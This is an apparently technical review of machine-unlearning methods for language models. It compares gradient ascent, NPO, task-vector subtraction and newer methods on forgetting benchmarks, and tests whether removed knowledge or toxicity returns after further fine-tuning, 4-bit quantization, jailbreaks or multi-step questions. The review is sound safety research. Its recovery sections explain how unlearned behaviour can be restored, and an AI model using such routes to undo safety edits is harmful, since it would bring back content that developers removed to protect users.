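Plain ascent and plain NPO removed everything, including the material the model was supposed to keep, while subtraction removed almost nothing. The repaired versions of ascent fell in between, and none came close to the retrained model on all three measures. NPO with a retain loss nearly stopped the model from reciting the news articles but left most of its knowledge of their contents, so a test of recitation alone would have made the removal look far more complete than it was.

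Lee and colleagues put their paper online on 8 July 2024 and revised it six days later. In the revised introduction, they call task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorised material and write that the method sharply reduces utility. Their own table contradicts both statements. They also write that every method cut utility by at least 24.2%, but in the table subtraction raised it slightly on News and lowered it by only 3% on Books. These passages may describe an earlier set of results. Anyone who cites the introduction as evidence for subtraction would therefore misreport what the experiment found.

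In the privacy test, an attacker looks at how well the model predicts a text and guesses whether the text was in its training data. A score of 0 means that the attacker does as well as against the retrained model, and Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5 and 5. On News, subtraction scored −99.8, the same as the original model. Ascent with a retain loss scored 108.1, because the model now gave the forgotten articles suspiciously low probabilities. Plain ascent came closest to passing, at 5.2, but that model couldn't answer any of the questions.

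### Why subtraction removed so little

Lee and colleagues made the task vector by fine-tuning the model on the forget set for ten more epochs, then subtracted the whole vector, without scaling it by λ. On Books, the model could already recite the novels almost perfectly, so it had little left to learn from further fine-tuning, which probably produced a very short vector, as in the one-weight model.

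That explanation works less well for News, where recall started at 58.4. Another method in the benchmark suggests that the strength of the subtraction was the problem. Who's Harry Potter uses a copy trained in the same way, but subtracts its predictions instead of its weights:

p_new = p₀ − α(p_copy − p₀)

Here p₀ and p_copy are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the copy. This method, whose strength α is adjustable, lowered recall on News from 58.4 to 19.7 but also halved the score on retained articles. The copy had evidently learned something that could be used to suppress the articles. A larger λ might therefore have made weight subtraction work too. Huang and colleagues got their own version to work by increasing its strength to 4.

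Their figures for plain subtraction on the news articles match Lee and colleagues' figures to the decimal. The later paper probably reused the earlier numbers, so the two papers should count as one failure of subtraction, not two.

The small number of test questions is a further weakness. Jin and colleagues count only 100 items in each of the three memorisation tests for News, although the unlearning data contain 2,669. The 2025 paper *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* argues that the benchmark's tests cover too little of the forgotten text to support robust conclusions. With 100 questions, the rise from 63.9 to 66.2 after subtraction is meaningless, but 66.2 is still meaningfully above zero, at least for the articles tested.

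The facts a model should retain are harder to cover. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) points out that a model should keep every fact unrelated to the target, a far larger set than the facts it should forget.

### Removing a fact and the facts that imply it

A model can forget a fact and still hold enough information for someone to deduce it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can deduce the parent-child link from them.

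They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can derive it from what remains. Let K be all the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost and R a set of logical rules. Deep unlearning of a fact k requires that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. There are usually several ways to achieve this. In the example, the model could lose either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father, as well as the target. Wu and colleagues look for minimal sets, from which no fact could be left out, and score a method against whichever set U\* it comes closest to removing:

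recall = |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

accuracy = the share of facts outside U\* that the model still knows

If the three facts about the Ross family were the only facts, a model that lost just the target fact would have a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

The test data describe 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on these facts and then removed 55 of the relationships one at a time, restarting from the fine-tuned model each time. They varied the number of steps for ascent and NPO, and the scaling coefficient for subtraction, so this is much closer to a fair comparison than most. The table gives accuracy once recall reaches 0.8.

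| Model | Plain ascent | NPO | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Plain ascent beat subtraction on all four models. On Llama 2 7B, ascent lost 23% of the other facts, while subtraction lost 36%. Ascent also did better when Wu and colleagues instead fixed accuracy at 0.8 or more and measured recall on the two Llama models. It reached 0.75 and 0.73, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 for subtraction.

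No method reached 0.8 on both measures, even though each run targeted only one fact. The run also had to remove whatever implied that fact, and having to remove what can be more than ten facts in total explains some of the difficulty. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without losing much accuracy.

Ascent probably did well because the forget set was tiny. Forgetting a single sentence takes few steps, so a researcher who checks several stopping points can stop before the model collapses. Subtraction is at a disadvantage here because the model already knows the sentence well.

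When gradient ascent had reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of the family relationships did. A developer who tested only birthplaces and jobs would have greatly underestimated the damage.

### Five requests in a row

Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested how well subtraction works when requests come one after another, which Lee and colleagues had tested only for ascent and NPO. They used Phi-1.5 and made five successive requests, each to forget four of TOFU's invented authors. For the existing methods, they halved the learning rate after every request to make collapse less likely.

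The first two columns below show how closely the model's answers about the authors in that request still match the correct ones. The original model scores above 0.96. Wuerkaixi and colleagues treat about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. Utility combines several tests of retained knowledge and started at 0.524.

| Method | Overlap, request 1 | Overlap, request 5 | Utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 |
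|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, retain loss | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 |
| Ascent, divergence penalty | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.396 | 0.358 | 0.206 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 |
| NPO, divergence penalty | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.279 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.296 |
| SKU | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.493 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| ALKN, their own method | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 |

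The best comparison is between plain subtraction and ascent with a divergence penalty, because they removed almost exactly the same amount on the first and fifth requests. Subtraction left more utility both times. Ascent with a retain loss looks much worse, but its overlap of 0.10 on the last request is far lower than needed, so its utility of 0.081 partly reflects excessive forgetting.

Subtraction still reduced the model's utility by 43% over the five requests. Part of this loss is the small damage from each request adding up. The rest comes from what Wuerkaixi and colleagues call cascading degradation, the extra damage from running later requests at full strength on authors the model has already partly forgotten.

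The one-weight model shows how this happens with subtraction. An unwanted answer starts at a weight of 1, and five steps of fine-tuning raise the weight by 0.97. If an earlier request has already lowered the weight to 0, five steps raise it by 1.60, because fine-tuning takes bigger steps when an answer is less likely. Subtracting that increase with λ = 1 takes the weight to −1.60, although there was less left to remove. Ascent overshoots in the same way, lowering the weight by 3.68 when it starts at 0, compared with 2.11 when it starts at 1.

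Wuerkaixi and colleagues checked this by comparing procedures at matched levels of forgetting. Utility fell much further when the model unlearned a set of authors through successive requests than when it unlearned them all at once. The loss also depended on how the requests were related. Llama 2 lost less utility when a Harry Potter book followed a set of news articles than when it followed another Harry Potter book.

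### Making subtraction cope with successive requests

Their own method, Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), still subtracts a task vector, but it changes how the copy learns in three ways:

- It gives less weight to tokens that the model has already partly forgotten.
- It gradually restricts training to 30% of the weights, favouring ones that earlier requests didn't use.
- It uses a lower learning rate for any weights that earlier requests did use.

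For the first change, each token's loss is multiplied by

σ(10(p − 1))

where p is the token's probability before the request. A token with a probability of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and a token with a probability of 0.5 gets only 0.007. The copy therefore learns almost nothing about text that the model no longer predicts confidently.

All three changes helped. Final utility was 0.453 with all of them, 0.335 without the first, 0.389 without the second and 0.377 without the third. The method kept 87% of the model's utility on this test, though Wuerkaixi and colleagues write in their introduction that it keeps over 95%.

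The derivation of the formula for the second change seems to lose a minus sign. The formula is meant to select weights where forgetting also helps performance on the retain set, but the printed version favours weights whose forget and retain gradients have the same sign. Subtraction moves the weights along the forget gradient, so when the signs agree it raises the retain loss as well. If the experiments used the printed formula, the benefit must have come from changing fewer weights, or different ones for each request, rather than from choosing weights that were safe to change.

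### A competition entry that tried both

SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a public competition in unlearning. Its organisers supplied models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and a benchmark, *LUME LLM Unlearning with Multitask Evaluations*. The benchmark has three kinds of text to forget: invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real documents from the training data. The final score was the average of a test of forgotten and retained text, a privacy test, and accuracy on a set of exam questions called MMLU. The organisers rejected 7-billion-weight models that scored below 0.371 on MMLU.

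Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on the 1B and 7B models in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4*. Their version of ascent ended with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Subtraction came sixth out of 24 on the 1B model, and ascent came seventh out of 14 valid entries on the 7B model.

| Model and method | Final score | Forgotten and retained text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
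| 1B, ascent then fine-tuning | 0.357 | 0 | 0.229 |
| 1B, subtraction | 0.416 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 7B, ascent then fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| 7B, subtraction | 0.399 | 0 | 0.247 |

Subtraction's sixth place is little evidence of how well the method works, because most of its final score came from 0.98 on the privacy test. The model scored zero on the main task and close to chance on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25. Even the winning 1B entry scored only 0.242 on MMLU, so MMLU scores could hardly be used to distinguish a damaged small model from a healthy one.

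The 7B results are more informative. After ascent and fine-tuning, the model completed a forgotten biography with a fluent but different address. After subtraction, it answered a question about a social security number with strings of repeated fragments, and its MMLU score disqualified it. It nevertheless has the higher final score in the table. That score implies about 0.95 on the privacy test, so the attacker could learn almost nothing from a model that produced gibberish. (The privacy figures that Salas-Jimenez and colleagues list for the 7B model don't fit their final scores, so some of them may be misprints or use a different scale.)

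Salas-Jimenez and colleagues did little tuning of either method. They used common default settings and subtracted the whole vector, so a smaller λ might have avoided the damage to the 7B model. They also tried training only on names, numbers and other identifying details, which should have left ordinary words unaffected. This didn't help, and on the 7B model it reduced the main score for ascent from 0.478 to zero.

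Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, also had trouble with gradient ascent on the 1B model. They added a divergence penalty and reported effective forgetting but poor utility.

### Do results about knowledge carry over to behaviour?

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested whether one unlearning loss can work both for removing dangerous knowledge and for removing toxic language, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They started from representation misdirection (RMU) rather than ascent or subtraction. RMU trains a model to turn its internal representation of forget examples towards a random direction while leaving its representation of retain examples unchanged.

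A version of this loss designed for dangerous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues then built a loss specifically for toxicity. At each of nine layers, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction d that best separates toxic from harmless text, and penalised

(h·d)²

where h is the model's representation of a toxic example at that layer. The penalty is zero when the representation has no component along the toxic direction. This lowered toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

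They attribute the difference to how models store facts and toxicity. Recall of a fact depends heavily on particular positions in a sentence, such as the subject, whereas the toxic direction changes from layer to layer. They also cite earlier work which found that preference training makes a model less toxic without removing the internal features that produce toxic text.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the type of target. Atil and colleagues found that acting on only one or two layers barely reduced toxicity, so part of the gain may come from acting on nine. They also don't report how the toxicity loss performs on dangerous knowledge. They do show that a good loss for knowledge can be a poor one for toxicity, so rankings from knowledge benchmarks are unreliable for behaviour.

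Ascent and subtraction may transfer better than RMU, because they learn from the tokens of the forget set and don't require the developer to choose a layer or a direction. But SKU's advantage over plain subtraction did not carry over from harmful answers to facts. SKU cut harmful answers from Llama 2 7B far more than plain subtraction did, and with better fluency. In the TOFU test, it did about as well as plain subtraction after one request and clearly worse after five. The models and procedures differ, so the type of target may not be the cause. Still, a developer who chose between the two methods using the TOFU results would probably have picked the one that was worse at removing harmful answers.

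There are good reasons to expect such reversals. In *MUSE*, TOFU and the family test, researchers first fine-tune a model on the target facts and then remove them. Wuerkaixi and colleagues describe the model's memory of the news articles as relatively shallow. Undoing a recent change to the weights is a different and possibly easier problem than removing a tendency to insult people or answer dangerous questions, which usually comes from pre-training on a vast range of text.

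Benchmarks that penalise excessive forgetting also score gradient ascent too low as a way to remove harmful behaviour, since a developer can't remove such behaviour too thoroughly. Their penalties for damage to the rest of the model's behaviour are justified.

ALKN shows that a repair can depend on the target. Its weighting suits memorised text, where most tokens start with a high probability. Suppose the possible first words of a harmful answer are "Gun", at 0.70, and "Fire", at 0.10. The formula gives "Gun" a weight of about 0.05 and "Fire" about 0.0001, so the copy would learn almost nothing about answers that begin with "Fire", and a user who asks often enough would still get one.

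Some of the findings about facts probably apply to dangerous instructions. A model that has lost a recipe for a poison might reconstruct it from ordinary chemistry, just as it can work out who Wyatt's mother is. A developer who removes one kind of dangerous answer each month would also be making a series of closely related removal requests, which is when Wuerkaixi and colleagues saw the most damage. Toxic language is less like what these tests covered, since a model doesn't derive an insult from other facts.

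## Does the removed behaviour come back?

A model that gives few harmful responses straight after unlearning may only be suppressing the behaviour. To check, researchers train the model a little further, store its weights at lower precision, or ask it rephrased and multi-step questions. Barez and colleagues list resistance to further training as a separate requirement for unlearning, and cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored what a model had supposedly lost. Gradient ascent and its variants often do badly on all these tests. Subtraction did better in the one benchmark in this report that includes it, but that benchmark covers only facts and doesn't test further training.

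### After a little further training

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget some of TOFU's invented authors. They then briefly fine-tuned each resulting model, either on the retained authors alone or on retained and forgotten authors together. The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten authors, where 0.4 means the model can complete the last 40% of an answer. Distance is the length of the total change in the weights during unlearning.

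| Method | After unlearning | After training on retained authors | After training on both | Utility after unlearning | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 | – |
| Plain ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.569 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.748 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.769 |

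Training on both sets barely raised the score of the retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten authors. The same training raised the plain-ascent model's score from 0.086 to 0.401. If ascent had erased the material, that model should have learned it about as slowly as the retrained one, so much of it must still have been in the weights.

After plain ascent, training on the retained authors alone more than tripled the score, although this data contained nothing about the forgotten authors. It also raised utility from 0.199 to 0.598, about the same as the retrained model's. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore probably general damage that ordinary training repaired. A user who trains a published model further could bring back the forgotten material by accident.

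Toxic language can return too. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, REPO, with NPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and others. REPO trains the model so that a small classifier cannot distinguish the model's internal representations of toxic text from those of harmless text, while a divergence penalty preserves the model's predictions on the harmless text. Unlike plain ascent and subtraction, REPO needs a harmless continuation for every toxic one.

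The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Before unlearning, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486. The last column shows results from a test that alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After harmless training | After toxic training | With a jailbreak | With altered representations |
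|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.453 | 0.461 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

NPO is the only ascent-type method in this comparison. On GPT-2 Medium, training on a handful of toxic examples reversed 52% of NPO's reduction in toxicity, compared with 29% of REPO's. NPO's scores on Gemma look stable only because it had removed so little toxicity. On prompts like those used for unlearning, NPO raised Gemma's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.247, and further toxic training raised it to 0.255. The corresponding scores on GPT-2 Medium were 0.281 before unlearning, 0.143 after it and 0.202 after the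 toxic training.

The study by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also lists a baseline that subtracts "toxic vectors" from the model's activations while it runs. This baseline leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't task-vector subtraction, and the robustness table has no results for it. The study therefore provides no evidence on how durable task-vector subtraction is.

### After rounding the weights

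Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can restore forgotten text. (This is not the Zhang who introduced NPO.) The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

step = largest absolute weight in the block / 2^(N−1)

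where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.4. With 4 bits, the step is 0.05. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.110 to 0.102, both values round to 0.10 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.003, so the stored values are about 0.109 and 0.103 and most of the change survives.

Rounding erases any change smaller than half a step if the weight starts exactly on a rounding point. If the weight starts near a boundary between two points, a small change can still alter its rounded value. For example, with a step of 0.05, lowering a weight from 0.126 to 0.118 changes its rounded value from 0.15 to 0.10. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding points, a change of 0.008 alters the stored value of 16% of them. The other 84% end up with the same values as in a rounded copy of the original model.

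Developers often keep unlearning changes this small to protect utility. Zhang and colleagues note that three unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 for ordinary training of several large models. Retain terms also keep the weights close to their starting values.

They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own, with a retain loss, or with a divergence penalty. The table shows their results on the *MUSE* news articles. Each arrow goes from the full-precision result to the 4-bit result.

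| Method | Recall of forgotten text | Questions, forgotten | Questions, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Plain ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ascent, retain loss | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Ascent, divergence penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
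| Plain NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO, divergence penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

After rounding to 4 bits, models unlearned with any of the four methods that include a retain term answered questions about the forgotten articles almost as well as the original model rounded the same way. On average across the tests, models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding gave much the same results.

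Rounding the weights to 4 bits did not bring back the forgotten articles after plain gradient ascent, but only because ascent had destroyed the model. After plain NPO, rounding partly reversed the model's collapse, restoring some of the knowledge the model was meant to keep along with the forgotten articles. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model therefore needs to test that version, even if the full-precision one has passed every test.

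### After indirect questions

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests six methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and task-vector subtraction, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B. Its data come from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. The researchers tuned each method separately for each model, aiming for meaningful forgetting without collapse. For subtraction, they tried scaling coefficients of 1 and 4.

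The benchmark turns direct questions into six kinds of multi-step question. If a model should forget that someone was a French citizen, for example, a multi-step question might be about the continent of that person's citizenship. Other kinds require the model to eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from a false consequence. Forgetting is the relative drop in accuracy:

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

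A second score, the recovery rate, is the share of forgotten questions that the model answers correctly again under one of three tests: sampling several answers, altering the prompt, or storing the model at 4 bits. The table gives recovery rates for direct questions, and its multi-step column is the average over the six kinds.

| Model and method | Forgotten, direct (%) | Forgotten, multi-step (%) | Recovered by sampling (%) | Recovered by altered prompt (%) | Recovered at 4 bits (%) |
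|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ascent | 72.0 | 70.9 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 71.9 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 30.9 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, subtraction | 59.0 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, ascent | 29.3 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 28.4 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, subtraction | 60.9 | 52.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, ascent | 17.6 | 28.4 | 82.6 | 95.0 | 77.7 |
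| Qwen3 32B, NPO | 58.9 | 49.1 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, subtraction | 69.0 | 59.0 | 32.5 | 29.9 | 56.8 |

Subtraction had the lowest recovery rate of the three in every test except the altered prompt on Qwen3 14B. Combining a method's forget quality with its recovery rate gives an estimate of how much forgetting would survive 4-bit storage. On Llama, 39% of the forgotten answers came back after subtraction, so about 36% of the original accuracy would still be missing, compared with about 10% for ascent. On the two Qwen models, the figures would be about 20% and 30% for subtraction, and 6% and 4% for ascent. These estimates assume that rounding doesn't break any answers that unlearning had left intact.

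All three methods showed weaknesses on the multi-step questions. After subtraction on Llama, forget quality was 63.5% on questions that chain two facts and 27.6% on those that reason backwards. Answers to elimination questions were among the hardest to suppress on every model, possibly because ruling out alternatives makes the answer easier to guess. Recovery rates were usually higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones. After subtraction on Llama, storing the model in 4-bit form restored 47.1% of the forgotten multi-step answers and 39.0% of the direct ones.

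These figures have no retrained model for comparison. In the sampling test, one correct answer in five attempts counts as recovery, so a lucky guess could count even if the model had lost the fact. The methods also removed different amounts initially and may have damaged the models differently, so subtraction's lead was not measured at equal utility. The benchmark excludes implicit harmful behaviours, and its recovery tests involve no further training.

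### Does a larger change last longer?

Some measurements fit the expectation that small edits do little damage to the model but are easy to undo, while large edits last longer but do more damage. REPO changed the weights of GPT-2 Small more than NPO or DPO did, and toxicity stayed lower after further training. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Siddiqui and colleagues that linked greater distance from the original weights to greater resistance to the behaviour's return.

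Zhang and colleagues deliberately made larger changes to the model by raising the learning rate and training only the parts with the largest forget gradients. For ascent with a retain loss on the Harry Potter books, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on questions about the forgotten text from 33.7 to 4.8. But at full precision, the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and on a test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero. With the same changes, NPO with a retain loss kept most of its scores on those two tests, but its score on retained questions fell from 57.0 to 46.1.

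Distance alone predicts recovery poorly, however. In the TOFU experiment, RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, yet training on both sets raised extraction strength by 0.637 after RMU and by 0.205 after NPO. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and this increase, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a smaller increase. When the models made by their own method were excluded, the correlation was −0.10.

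They also added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving them almost as far as their own method did. The model's accuracy on questions about hacking fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training didn't raise that accuracy, but only because the noise had removed almost nothing.

Their explanation concerns which weights change. In a linear layer, the gradient for one weight is

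∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂z_i)·x_j

where x_j is the input that the weight multiplies and z_i is the output it contributes to. If x_j is zero on harmless text, harmless training cannot move that weight. An edit there would survive such training and also leave the model's output on harmless text alone, so it would be both durable and clean. Training on harmful examples makes x_j active again, which weakens the protection.

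To test this, Chen and colleagues zeroed a few per cent of the weights, choosing ones that mattered more to the forgotten authors than to the retained ones. One version had about the same utility as NPO (0.494 against 0.487), although it had moved the weights more than a hundred times as far. Training on both sets then raised its extraction strength from 0.099 to 0.201, and NPO's from 0.126 to 0.331. At least on TOFU, a large edit can therefore be more durable than a small one without a greater loss of utility.

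The shape of the loss around the new weights may matter as well. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights can reverse the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimization trains against the worst small change ε:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

where ρ limits the size of the change. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that this made NPO more resistant to further training, including training on unrelated news, maths problems and film reviews. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the gains were inconsistent and often reduced utility.

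### What this implies for subtraction

None of the relearning experiments above includes task-vector subtraction. Zhang and colleagues also left it out of their main rounding tests, so the only rounding results for it here are the leak benchmark's, on facts. These studies don't show whether insults or harmful answers return when someone trains a model edited this way further or stores it at 4 bits.

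One possible reason for subtraction's lower recovery rates is that larger weight changes are less likely to be lost in rounding. If the task vector changes a weight by 0.008 at λ = 1, it changes it by 0.032 at λ = 4. With a rounding step of 0.05, the smaller change alters the stored value of 16% of such weights, and the larger one alters 64%. This explanation is an inference, and subtraction's advantage could also come from the direction of the change.

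Further training could be more of a problem. In the one-weight model from earlier, 100 steps of fine-tuning followed by subtraction with λ = 1 lower the weight from 1 to −2.6. Only six ordinary training steps on the unwanted answer bring it back above 1, because training takes large steps when an answer is unlikely. After 100 steps of ascent, which lower the weight to −96, bringing it back takes about 100 steps. In this model, subtraction is gentler than ascent but easier to reverse, because the task vector is short and so changes the weight less. A larger λ would slow the return but increase the risk of damage.

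The TOFU results show that ordinary training can reverse even a destructive ascent run. If Chen and colleagues are right about which weights matter, PerTA should make subtraction harder for harmless training to undo, because it removes more of the vector where the forget gradient is larger than the retain gradient. TaLoS might have the opposite effect, because it freezes the weights the unwanted ability depends on most.
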